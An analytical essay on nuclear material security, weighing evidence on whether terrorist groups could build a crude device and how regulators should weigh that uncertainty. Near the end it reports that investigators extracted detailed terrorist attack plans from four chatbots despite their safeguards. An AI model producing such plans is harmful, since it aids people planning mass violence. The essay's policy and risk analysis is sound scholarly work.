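The test was small, too. Duke planned eventually to use mixed oxide fuel for up to 40% of a reactor's core, which would have meant far more plutonium on site and probably for longer. The board expressly left open which exemptions would be appropriate then, and the question seems never to have come up. The campaign group Friends of the Earth told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Termination of Plutonium Fuel (MOX) Test by Duke Energy Impacts MOX Use* (2009) that Duke had ended the test, which the group called a failure. According to the NRC, construction of the American plant that was to make the fuel began in 2007, and the Energy Department later proposed stopping it because of the cost.

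No later licensing decision seems to have relied on the view of attractiveness in CLI-05-14. The League and two other groups later challenged the licence for the American fuel plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected their petition in CLI-15-09, another *Memorandum and Order*. But the Commission had contrasted Catawba with this kind of site, so the reasoning behind the exemptions would have been little use there.

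The NRC has since written special security provisions for reactors that use mixed oxide fuel. A new applicant could rely on those instead of the Catawba rulings. If the NRC deletes the provisions, as it proposed in 2026, the rulings may again be the closest thing to guidance for an owner who wants to use plutonium fuel in a US power reactor.

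## What is known about whether a non-state group could build a nuclear device?

The judges in the Catawba case were not convinced that terrorist organizations would lack the expertise to use plutonium fuel in a weapon. Most official studies since 1977 have similarly concluded that a capable group could possibly build a crude nuclear device if it had enough material. But there is no convincing evidence that any group has ever had enough, so nobody has observed an attempt to build one. The evidence on whether a group could succeed consists of paper designs, expert judgements and two terrorist programmes that stopped early.

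### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public information. The experiment was named after the "Nth country", the term US analysts used when they worried about which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, has posted the parts of the laboratory's reports that the Energy Department released. The department blacked out most of the substance, including the major conclusions.

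David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers to gain influence abroad. They could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the organizers feared that a raised eyebrow in conversation might give something away.

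The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the team, working part-time, took nearly three. It finished its report in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" the following April. Dobson and Selden didn't learn whether their design could work until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

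The team could probably have finished the design work in less than three years. It chose the harder of the two approaches the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and admitted that the other would have been much quicker. Two reviewers remarked that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results than about how appealing the problem was.

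In other respects the physicists had advantages. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had salaries and a good library, and the police were not looking for them. They were standing in for a state rather than a non-state group, and the experiment assumed that this imaginary country had laboratories and factories. Its plutonium plants were estimated to cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

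A paper design leaves the practical work untested. Nobody had to obtain the material, handle it safely, make the parts accurately or find out why one didn't fit. The participants said a machine shop could have worked from their report, but no shop ever did. A professional with access to secret knowledge also reassured them that the design would work, while a terrorist group with the same drawings would have to trust its own calculations.

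*Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Bunn and Wier, 2006) describes two later demonstrations. In 1977 a Princeton undergraduate designed a bomb for a senior paper, which earned an A before the government classified it. Decades later, Senator Joseph Biden asked the US weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the nuclear material could make a crude bomb. The laboratories said yes, and a few months later they built a device, without its nuclear material, using only parts that anyone could legally buy, and brought it to a secure room in the Senate. This shows that the parts were available, but weapons laboratory staff assembled them, so it is weak evidence of what amateurs could do.

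### What the official studies concluded

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, drawing on classified information, wrote that a small group with no access to secret literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device". *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of the same study, limits this claim to "some clever and competent" groups. It also reports that experts disagree substantially about whether terrorists would try.

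Other government studies have been less cautious. Bunn and Wier quote a 1998 Defense Department report saying that groups with the material "can likely produce" a device with a significant yield. "Likely" is much stronger than "could possibly", and readers without a security clearance can't tell whether new evidence prompted the change.

Bunn and Wier consider *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* by Mark, Taylor, Eyster and colleagues (1987) the most authoritative unclassified treatment, partly because it was something of a negotiated statement among experts with differing views. It came from a private international task force of scientists and engineers. The Los Angeles Times' *The Ultimate Terror* (1986) reported the task force's broader warning that nuclear terrorism was still unlikely but a growing danger. US authorities had responded to about a hundred nuclear threats in the previous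 eleven years, all of them hoaxes.

Mark and colleagues concluded that people new to the field could build a crude device if they met a number of requirements. The team would need knowledge and skills beyond those of a group that hijacks vehicles or raids plants. They could work quickly once they had the material only if they had prepared long and carefully and the material came in the form they had prepared for. The IAEA makes a similar assumption about preparation when it sets conversion times for states, but a state is much more likely to have prepared.

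Both sides can quote this study by Mark and colleagues. A file of extracts from it on the University of Vermont's website is titled *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, although the extracts include the conclusion that newcomers could build one. Most of the passages that stress the difficulty concern sophisticated devices, small and light enough to move easily. Mark and colleagues thought a "fly-by-night" group could not build these, and noted that even experienced weapons laboratories sometimes made mistakes.

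The most recent official study is the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which Congress ordered. Its committee worked for eighteen months and saw classified information. It found that the most significant barrier to building an improvised device is getting enough nuclear material, not expertise. It still called construction challenging, and expected such a device to be unreliable, unpredictable in yield and prone to going off by accident. The committee did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon or an improvised device.

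The same report says that states almost entirely control the expertise to design nuclear weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that expertise is not the main barrier, unless a crude device needs much less knowledge than a professional designer has. Optimists and pessimists disagree roughly about whether it does.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. The National Academies cite the 1977 assessment, and Bunn and Wier rely on both that assessment and the work of Mark and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the later studies partly repeat the first.

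### Where Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda stopped

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, repeatedly tried and failed to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology, according to the National Academies. It remained very far from having a bomb. Mined uranium needs enrichment, and Bunn and Wier, who take the threat of nuclear terrorism very seriously, call it virtually inconceivable that terrorists could make their own highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

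Al-Qaeda seems to have made more progress on design, but no more on obtaining nuclear material. The National Academies describe alleged attempts to buy weapons and material in the 1990s, efforts to recruit insiders, and work on a design that included explosive tests in Afghanistan without nuclear material. Bunn and Maslin report in *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected* that two senior Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden to discuss nuclear weapons. Maslin is a retired Russian general who was in charge of securing his country's nuclear weapons. Al-Qaeda lost its Afghan sanctuary when the Taliban fell in 2001, and Bunn and Wier think this significantly disrupted its nuclear work.

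Al-Qaeda's technical ability is hard to judge. Bunn and Wier call its nuclear efforts rather modest in sophistication but warn that the evidence is limited. The group reportedly concluded that trying to make nerve gas with its own experts had wasted effort and money. Yet Bunn and Maslin quote a US intelligence judgement that al-Qaeda could build a crude nuclear device if it got the material. That judgement came before investigators learned what al-Qaeda had been doing in Afghanistan, so it must have been based more on a general view of how hard the task is than on anything al-Qaeda had built.

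Neither group got far enough to have to make a device out of real material. Their failures are good evidence that the material is hard to get, but much weaker evidence of how hard the other steps are, although Aum's interest in mining suggests that having money doesn't guarantee a sensible plan.

### The case that a crude device is feasible

Matthew Bunn of Harvard has probably argued more persistently than anyone that a non-state group could build a nuclear device. He and Maslin argue that a crude, unsafe and unreliable bomb is "dramatically simpler" to make than the weapon a state would want, which has to be safe to store, work every time and fit on a missile. A terrorist group needs only one device that works once, and may not mind much if the yield is uncertain.

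Sceptics often cite Iraq, which failed to build a weapon in the 1980s and 1990s despite ample money and a dedicated team. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, concludes from this that building one would probably take many years, and that a terrorist group without a state's resources would find it harder still. Bunn and Wier reply that this confuses producing the nuclear material with making a bomb from it. Iraq spent billions on producing the material, a step that a group with stolen material would skip.

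That is a good answer to the Iraq argument. Bunn and Wier also cite a Defense Department estimate that producing the material is 90% of the difficulty, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. The department noted that material production took more than 90% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. A tenth of the Manhattan Project was still enormous, and we can't infer from one programme's budget whether a small group could manage the rest. A better reason to agree with Bunn is that, unlike the wartime scientists, later groups know a bomb can be built and have decades of published physics to draw on.

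Bunn and Wier also think the work could be distressingly quick. They point to the Energy Department's rule that guards must keep intruders from reaching some material at all. But that rule is a precaution that would make sense even if nobody knew how long assembly took.

Bunn doesn't think an attack is likely in any given year. Bunn and Roth (2017) call terrorist use of a nuclear bomb a low-probability event, and Bunn and Maslin say that making and delivering one would be among the most complex operations any terrorist group has attempted. Bunn argues that governments can't count on a sophisticated group failing once it has the material, which is consistent with most groups failing.

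### Does the skill exist on paper?

The classic argument that nuclear weapons are hard to build comes from "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. As the National Security Archive summarizes it, weapons work depends on specific skills that people acquire through practice and personal contact. Designers also rely on the shared judgement of a community in which senior colleagues review what junior ones propose. If that is right, published documents leave out much of what a builder needs, and the skill could be lost, or "uninvented", if everyone who had it retired.

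Frank said something similar when he briefed officials on the Nth Country Experiment. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

The experiment suggests that the design stage needs less weapons-specific judgement than MacKenzie and Spinardi imply, at least for people as able as the three newcomers. They produced a workable design without a senior designer to guide them, and the laboratory had deliberately cut them off from the hints that pass between colleagues. But they had learned how to do physics in good university departments, and that is partly tacit knowledge too. The experiment also left out the workshop stage, where written instructions tend to be least adequate.

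The disagreement is about what kind of tacit knowledge a crude device requires. If that knowledge is specific to nuclear weapons, perhaps only a few thousand people have it (this number is a guess), and nearly all of them work or used to work for governments. If ordinary engineering and metalworking skill is enough, far more people already have it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence about the culture of weapons laboratories applies mostly to the refined weapons those laboratories make. Bunn can accept nearly all of that evidence and still argue that terrorists would be building something cruder.

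Recruiting an experienced person would be a shortcut, but perhaps only a partial one. The National Academies list several kinds of expert that a group might need, including chemists, engineers and metallurgists, and one recruit is unlikely to have all of that expertise.

### Twenty steps, or four?

The political scientist John Mueller uses probability to argue that such a plot would be difficult, drawing on the work of the security analyst Michael Levi. According to Kwok's summary, a group would have to complete twenty steps, and failure at any of them would end the plot. Even if no single step is impossible, completing all twenty could be nearly impossible.

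If the steps are independent and the chance of completing each is *p*, the chance of completing all twenty is *p*²⁰. That is about one in a million if *p* is 50%, and about 12% if *p* is 90%. (These percentages, and those below, are illustrative.) The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of completing each step, and nobody has data for that.

The number of steps depends partly on how the analyst chooses to divide the task. Moore's review essay *Nuclear Terrorism*, which argues that others have exaggerated the threat, lists four requirements: motivation, material, "mind-power" and movement. The National Academies list three. Dividing a task more finely shouldn't change the chance of completing it, because a step with an 81% chance of success becomes two steps with a 90% chance each. But someone who assigns about a 50% chance to every step will get a much lower estimate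 from a longer list.

Assuming that the steps are independent is a bigger problem. A group that has already solved ten hard problems is probably well organized and well funded, so its chance of solving the eleventh is better than average. If one group in ten is excellent and has a 95% chance at each step, while the rest have a 50% chance, the average chance per step is 54.5%. Multiplying that average across twenty steps gives a chance of roughly one in 190,000 of completing them all. But each excellent group has a 36% chance of completing all twenty, so the true chance for a group picked at random is about 3.6%, nearly all of which comes from the excellent groups.

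A failed step also doesn't necessarily end the plot. Aum Shinrikyo kept going after repeatedly failing to get what it wanted. If each try has a 50% chance of success, allowing up to three tries per step raises the chance of completing a step to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all twenty from one in a million to about 7%.

Discovery does end a plot, and the risk of it gives the sceptics a better argument than multiplication alone. Every purchase, recruit and failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice. If each try carries a 5% risk of exposure, a group that needs twenty tries has a 36% chance of staying hidden, and one that needs sixty has less than 5%. Lack of skill therefore makes discovery more likely, even if it never stops the group outright, because less skilled people need more tries.

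Bunn and Wier expect less exposure, because they think the team might be as small as a single al-Qaeda cell and might not need large fixed facilities. The National Academies' list of requirements is more demanding and includes a sanctuary, a technical facility, enough time and good operational security. Bunn and Maslin think finding stolen material or a finished bomb would be extraordinarily difficult, but they note that Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) is more optimistic about the defences that come after a theft, such as police work and border checks.

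A regulator can't simply adopt the sceptics' low overall probability, because it partly reflects existing security. The Academies attribute the low probability partly to programmes that secure weapons and material.

### Why the absence of an attack says little about skill

No terrorist has set off a nuclear device, but that may be because no group has had the material, not because none has the skill. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that some group has the skill and that none does. If no group ever gets the material, there will be no attack in either case, so another year without one should not change those odds.

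The inference would be stronger if groups had obtained material and then failed to use it, but there is little sign of that. Moore notes that of 662 confirmed trafficking incidents on the IAEA's list by the end of 2004, only 18 involved material of real concern for weapons. The material in those 18 incidents totaled well under one significant quantity of either plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

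There may be more cases than the known ones. The researcher Rensselaer Lee told a congressional subcommittee that some significant incidents go unreported and that competent smugglers are less likely to get caught than amateurs. Robin Frost, a Canadian government analyst, called it sophistry to treat a failure to find a large black market as proof of how well it hides, and Moore agrees. Frost is right that failing to find a market doesn't prove there is a hidden one. But Bunn and Maslin point out that the owners of nearly all the stolen material seized by authorities had never noticed it was missing. If owners rarely notice a theft, the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that there were none.

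If Frost and Moore are right that almost no nuclear material has reached terrorists, sceptics can't easily cite the absence of an attack as evidence that terrorists couldn't have built a device, because almost none would have had the material to try. The absence becomes some evidence of inability if Lee is right that a good deal of material has slipped through, since it suggests that the people who got it couldn't use it.

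Terrorists may have had other reasons not to try to build a nuclear device. *The Non-State Adversary* observed in 1977 that no terrorist incident in the previous fifty years had killed more than 150 people, although groups could have killed many more with ordinary explosives. It suggested that mass murder might alienate supporters and provoke a crackdown, but warned that a desperate group might behave differently. The attacks of September 2001 showed that the earlier record was a poor guide to how many people terrorists would be willing to kill.

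Watching a group attempt work of comparable difficulty would give better evidence of its skill. Al-Qaeda's disappointment with nerve gas is evidence of this kind, and it lowers the estimate of what the group could do at that time with the people it had.

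## If a group's capability is unknown, should protection stay at its full level?

Protection should stay at its full level in most cases, but not just because the group's capability is unknown. It also depends on what the protection costs, how much theft it prevents and how much harm a nuclear explosion would do. Regulators have only rough figures for these, so the most workable policy is probably a fixed minimum that nobody can lower by guessing at thieves' skill, with extra protection where the threat is greater.

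### The argument for giving no credit

The argument has four premises:

1. Defenders cannot reliably observe what a group is able to do.
2. A group's capability can grow without warning.
3. Stolen nuclear material stays usable for years.
4. A nuclear explosion in a city would do extreme harm.

The conclusion is that a regulator should give no credit for a group's inability to build a device unless somebody has proved it.

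Matthew Bunn notes in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) that thieves may be unsure how strong a site's defences are, but that defenders know far less about the thieves. He was writing about thieves' ability to break in, which criminals at least demonstrate now and then. Defenders know even less about a group's ability to build a device.

*The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* (Bunn, 2020) gives Islamic State as an example of sudden growth. The threat assessment of January 2014 did not mention the group, and by June it had seized much of Iraq and Syria. It later showed a clear capacity for disciplined manufacturing. But Bunn adds that it did nothing with the large radioactive sources in its territory, so a group that gains new abilities won't necessarily use them for nuclear purposes.

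Stolen plutonium and uranium last because they decay very slowly. Bunn considered whether nuclear workers in the former Soviet Union might have stolen some a decade earlier and hidden it. None of the documented seizures seemed to involve material stolen long before, and he concluded that old thefts were probably a small but not insignificant part of the black market.

If stolen material lasts and a group's skill can grow, its skill on the day of the theft is the wrong thing to measure. For example, a group that has no useful skill today but a 2% chance of acquiring it each year has a 33% chance of acquiring it within twenty years. These figures are invented and leave out the chance that someone else finds the material first. A regulator who credits a group's lack of skill is therefore predicting that the group will not acquire it for as long as the material might stay missing.

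Bunn estimated that an attack would cost $4 trillion, including some of the wider economic and political effects, but admitted that the harm is hard to express in money.

All four premises seem broadly right, and together they show that credit for a group's missing skill is unreliable. But none of them covers cost, so they don't establish that full protection is worth the money. A regulator could accept all four and still doubt that a fiftieth guard at a site justifies the expense.

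### Two estimates of the risk

Bunn's model breaks the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack into steps and multiplies them. In 2020 he ran it with one pessimistic and one optimistic set of inputs.

| Input | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Groups seeking a nuclear weapon | 2 | 1 |
| Chance per year that a group tries to get a weapon or material | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.19 | 0.10 |
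| Chance of making a workable bomb | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Risk of an attack over ten years | 27% | 0.78% |

The third row combines four routes that Bunn lists separately: the black market, theft by insiders, theft by outsiders and help from a state. With the optimistic inputs, the yearly risk is roughly 1 × 0.1 × 0.0975 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.00078, which adds up to about 0.78% over ten years.

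The two results differ by a factor of about 35, but the chance of making a workable bomb accounts for only a factor of two. Changing that one input in the pessimistic set from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the ten-year risk from 27% to about 15%. A regulator who took the more optimistic view of bomb-making could therefore halve the estimated risk at most. The chance of making a workable bomb would have to be far below 0.2 to justify a large cut in protection on this basis.

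Bunn calls even his lower estimate, which works out at about 1 in 1,300 a year, "far too high a risk" of losing a city. He compares it with the US safety goals for nuclear reactors, which allow a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of major core damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major release of radioactivity. He thinks the goal for nuclear terrorism should be stricter because the consequences are so horrifying.

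This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reactor goals apply to one reactor and Bunn's estimate covers the whole world. If some 400 reactors each just met the goal, we would expect a major release somewhere about once in 250 years, which is more often than Bunn's lower estimate of one attack in 1,300 years. So Bunn's case depends on a nuclear explosion being much worse than a reactor accident, which it very probably would be. At $4 trillion per attack, the lower estimate still implies an average loss of about $3 billion a year.

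All the inputs are judgements. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) report that expert estimates of the yearly chance of an attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little relevant data for a number to mean much. They note that Bunn based his 2006 figures for black-market attempts on two groups, neither of which obtained any material.

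Others find Bunn's numbers reasonable. A writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) rejected a claim that the risk was 20% a year and would have put it about ten times lower, but said Bunn's 2006 figure of just over 3% came from a plausible calculation.

Bunn says his model cannot provide "the answer". He wants people to put in their own numbers and see where they disagree, which is close to how Downes and Hobbs recommend using such models. But a regulator has to do more than find disagreements, because a site needs a definite number of guards.

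### When does protection pay for itself?

A break-even calculation avoids part of the problem. The regulator works out how high the chance that a thief could build a device would have to be to justify the cost of the protection, instead of estimating the actual chance.

Suppose a site can spend $10 million a year on extra protection that cuts the yearly chance of theft by 1 in 10,000. If a thief builds a device, the loss is $1 trillion. (All three figures are invented, and the example assumes that anyone who builds a device manages to use it.) If *p* is the chance that a thief could build one, the protection saves on average:

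1/10,000 × *p* × $1 trillion = *p* × $100 million a year

That exceeds the $10 million cost if *p* is more than 10%.

Whether the protection is worth buying depends on which of Bunn's inputs are used. His optimistic inputs give a group a 20% chance of making a workable bomb and a 40% chance of then delivering it, so the chance of doing both is 8%. The protection is then worth $8 million a year, which is less than it costs. With his pessimistic inputs, the chance of doing both is 28% and the protection is worth $28 million a year, which is more than it costs. If delivery were certain, the protection would be worth buying with either set of inputs, because the chances of making a bomb, 20% and 40%, are both above the break-even point of 10%.

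The other figures matter just as much. With the $4 trillion loss that Bunn assumed, the protection is worth its cost even on his optimistic inputs. It is not worth its cost if it cuts the chance of theft by only 1 in a million, even against thieves who are certain to succeed. A regulator may therefore be able to decide without knowing how capable the thieves are, if every plausible value of *p* falls on the same side of the break-even point.

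The decision is hard when plausible values of *p* fall on both sides. If experts can only narrow *p* to between 2% and 40%, the protection is worth between $2 million and $40 million a year. An official can't justify keeping the guards just by saying that nobody knows whether the group could build a weapon, or justify removing them just by saying that nobody has shown it could.

If the true figure is 2%, keeping the protection wastes $8 million a year. If it is 40%, dropping the protection costs an average of $30 million a year, after counting the money saved. Because wrongly dropping the protection is nearly four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the site should keep it if it thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the higher figure is right. The size of the possible loss, rather than ignorance itself, is a reason to lean towards protection under uncertainty. Somebody still has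 to judge whether the chance is above 21%.

### Three ways to decide

Regulators could use any of three rules when they don't know how capable thieves are.

| Rule | Assumed chance of building a device | Decision on the $10 million protection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The average of the plausible values, weighted by how likely each is | Buy it if the average is above 10% |
| Worst case | 100% | Buy it, and pay up to $100 million if necessary |
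| Fixed minimum with graded additions | 100% for the minimum, and an estimate for anything extra | Buy it if it belongs to the minimum, and otherwise weigh the cost |

Expected loss is the best rule when the estimates are reliable, because it counts costs as well as dangers. When a group's capability is unknown, the estimates are poor, and they also change with the decision. Bunn points out that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, look for the site least able to withstand them. If a regulator removes guards because thieves seem incapable, more thieves may try. The calculation should include these additional thieves, but nobody knows how many there would be.

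The worst-case rule can be applied without estimating skill. Its best-known version is a remark attributed to Dick Cheney, then US vice president, in November 2001. According to Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012), he said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda with a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" in its response. In the invented example, an official who treated a 1% chance this way would pay up to $100 million a year for protection worth $1 million.

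Bunn, Roth and Tobey make the fullest proposal for a fixed minimum in *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats*. They think every country with weapons-usable material should defend it against at least a modest group of well-armed, well-trained outsiders, a well-placed insider, and the two working together, and should also prepare for cyberattacks. They call this "a floor, not a ceiling". Countries with more dangerous terrorists or thieves would add to it, because security that would be ample in Canada might be hopelessly inadequate in Pakistan.

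They want a common minimum because capable criminals travel. In 2009 a gang with many members from Serbia carried out a sophisticated robbery of a cash depot in Sweden, which is not considered a high-threat country. Bunn and colleagues also report that nuclear security experts in several countries dismiss some tactics as implausible even though thieves have already used them against other kinds of target. A fixed minimum would protect against that complacency.

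This minimum describes people who can break in, but doesn't address whether they can build a bomb. It could naturally be extended to assume that anyone who steals the material can use it. The graded additions could then reflect intelligence about particular groups, and a mistake in those additions would do less damage because the minimum would still be in place.

The drawback is that somebody has to set the minimum. A low minimum gives a good deal of unstated credit for the difficulty thieves would face, while a very high one is in effect the worst-case rule. Choosing the level takes the same judgement about costs and dangers as the expected-loss rule, but governments would make it once, in advance, rather than each time a site asked for an exemption. That is probably the best reason to prefer this rule when capability is unknown.

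### What the National Academies advised

Congress faced a version of this problem when security at US nuclear weapons sites became much more expensive. The Energy Department's costs rose from $550 million in 2002 to around $930 million in 2010, according to a press release, *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities* (2011). Congress wanted to know whether probabilistic risk assessment could help. Engineers use this method to study reactor accidents, estimating the chance of each chain of failures and adding up the results.

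The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, advised against using it to design security "at this time". The public version of its report, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011), explains that there was no comprehensive analytical basis for defining an adversary's possible strategies or their chances of success. More precise numbers would therefore not have improved the planning much.

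The council recommended borrowing some techniques from risk assessment, inventing a wider variety of attack scenarios, and designing security around a "comprehensive and plausible range" of adversary capabilities. It did not conclude that the department should assume the worst. It also wanted sites to keep track of what information an adversary could obtain about them. It said that no risk method could determine how much security should cost, and that the government had to decide how much risk to accept, partly on nontechnical grounds.

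Later work supports this advice. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear terrorism, but described risk analysis as useful for comparing options and for narrower problems, such as how often to inspect a site. It added that risk information "cannot dictate decisions". In a second phase, the National Academies committee saw classified material and reported in a 2024 volume of the same title that its conclusions needed no changes. So the missing evidence does not seem to be in classified material, at least up to the level the committee could see.

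A regulator deciding how much credit to give adversary difficulty can therefore sensibly compare two guard arrangements against the same range of thieves, but it can't justify removing a barrier with a figure such as "a 5% chance that thieves could build a device".

### Objections to assuming the worst

The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks worst-case planning has no natural limit. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he complains that it counts only half of the costs and benefits and makes people prove that a nightmare is impossible before they act. Since people can imagine a disaster on either side of most decisions, it can justify any position or its opposite. He also says that it "validates ignorance", because people end up planning around what they don't know.

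A good objection to worst-case planning in general is that it can support opposite conclusions. If strict rules made plutonium fuel like Catawba's too expensive to use, for example, the surplus weapons plutonium would stay in storage, where somebody might steal it. A pessimist could cite that danger as a reason to relax the rules.

But refusing credit for missing skill is a much narrower policy than the one Schneier attacks. The regulator assumes the worst only about whether the thief could build a device, and estimates everything else as well as it can. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, this assumption can justify only a limited amount of protection, which is $100 million a year in the invented example. Assumptions about the size of the attacking force have no such limit, because a planner can always imagine more attackers.

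Schneier also believes that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it. At a site that already has full protection, reducing it is the change, so by his own principle the owner who wants credit has to justify the reduction. By the same principle, a regulator would have to justify any new requirement, which seems fair.

Planners can also make the opposite mistake, which is to assume an attack is unlikely and stop considering it because nobody has seen one like it. The National Academies quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". His warning is a reason to keep capable builders in the analysis, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on protecting against them.

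A different objection is that money spent guarding against unlikely events is not available for more likely dangers. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimate that extra domestic security cost the United States over $1 trillion in the decade after September 2001, including indirect costs such as airport delays. They calculate that to be worthwhile, the extra measures would have to stop 167 attacks a year that would each have done $1 billion of damage. They blame "probability neglect", in which officials concentrate on how bad an event would be and ignore how unlikely it is.

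Mueller and Stewart's total covers all domestic security, and they say most of the spending is aimed at fairly small attacks, even though officials talk about nuclear ones. Guarding nuclear material is a small part of it. Annual spending on that at the Energy Department's sites rose by about $380 million between 2002 and 2010. At Bunn's figure of $4 trillion per attack, the increase would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by about 1 in 10,500. It is impossible to say whether it did, but the required reduction is not absurdly large.

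Nuclear security planners can also divide their money badly. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) describes how the design basis threat grew out of a similar idea in reactor safety, the design basis accident. Reactor engineers found that planning for the worst credible accident led them to neglect more likely ones, so they began to estimate probabilities. Critics think security planners should do something similar, and some favour game theory, in which the defender spreads its money so that no target is especially rewarding to attack.

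Kirkham and Kuperman reply that a government doesn't know how much terrorists value each target, and that terrorists lack the full knowledge of a site's defences that game-theory models usually assume. They doubt that game theory would do better in practice than a design basis threat. But they accept the critics' point about waste, and anyone who wants full protection everywhere should accept it too. If theft is already very hard at one site, the next $10 million might do more good at a poorly guarded one.

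The last objection is that every design basis threat already assumes a limited number of attackers with limited equipment, so a regulator that refuses credit for missing skill may look inconsistent. Before September 2001, the NRC assumed a very small group of attackers, partly because intelligence agencies expected to detect any larger conspiracy. The attacks that month, by nineteen hijackers, showed that this expectation was wrong. Kirkham and Kuperman also argue that the NRC has let costs to industry influence its later limits, although the law bars it from considering cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

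They argue against further discounts, calling it "non-conservative and imprudent" to require less security on the assumption that terrorists would send a smaller force than they could. They propose defining one maximum credible threat for every site where theft or sabotage could be catastrophic, then openly dividing responsibility for defending against it between the owner and the government. Because they ask only that the risk be reduced as far as "available resources" allow, cost still affects the level of protection, but people can see where it does.

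A limit on the attacking force is also easier to justify than credit for missing skill. The site can test its guards against the assumed force, and the government can send help if a larger one arrives. Once material has been stolen, the site cannot correct for having underestimated the thieves' skill. The two assumptions are likely to be wrong together, because a group that can assemble a larger force than the regulator expected is more likely than most to have found people who could build a device.

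### When credit is defensible

A regulator can reasonably give credit without knowing a group's exact chance of building a device, as long as even the highest plausible chance is below the break-even point. This is most likely when the obstacle would stop almost anybody, such as the need for an industrial enrichment plant to make uranium usable in a weapon, and much less likely when the group could hire someone with the missing skill.

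Giving credit for a particular group's lack of skill requires evidence from investigators who would probably have noticed the skill if the group had it. Even then, the credit applies only to that group, and a store has to be safe from all other groups, including any that don't exist yet. Such evidence might justify not adding protection above the minimum, but it wouldn't justify lowering the minimum.

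A regulator can refuse to credit adversary difficulty without enforcing every rule to the letter. The Catawba licensing board gave no credit for terrorists' lack of expertise but still accepted Duke's substitute measures. An owner who wants a cheaper way to protect material can usually propose substitute measures, which an inspector can check, without arguing about what terrorists can do.

Any credit for missing skill should also have an end date, after which the owner has to justify it again. This limits the damage from a bad guess about skill, but restoring the guards won't recover material stolen while protection was low, and the thieves may keep it until they find someone who can use it.

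## Does AI reduce the difficulty that nuclear rules rely on?

AI can make it easier to learn and plan, but it can't supply plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Rules that assume thieves lack material should therefore remain more reliable than rules that assume they lack skill. The most relevant tests are classified, so it is hard to tell from public evidence how much easier AI makes the skilled work.

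### An adviser at each stage

To acquire material, a group has to get past a site's guards, barriers and alarms. AI could help with planning and with attacking the computers that the site's security depends on. OpenAI (2026) rates its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. In the earlier vault example, the guards arrived too late because an operator took two extra minutes to check an alarm. A computer attack that delayed the alarm would have the same effect.

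After an April conference of more than 100 experts, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) called for defences against AI-enhanced attacks on nuclear sites, including those "intended to enable material theft". Chatbots can already help people plan attacks in general, though a plan doesn't remove the armed guards at a nuclear site. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that federal investigators got detailed attack plans out of four leading chatbots in November, despite the chatbots' safeguards.

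Conversion, fabrication and assembly require equipment, a place to work and practical skill as well as knowledge. A chatbot can explain a textbook or find a mistake in a calculation. How much tacit knowledge a crude device requires is unsettled, so it is unclear whether that help would supply most of what a group lacks. For delivery, AI can probably offer only the planning help it gives anyone who has to move something.

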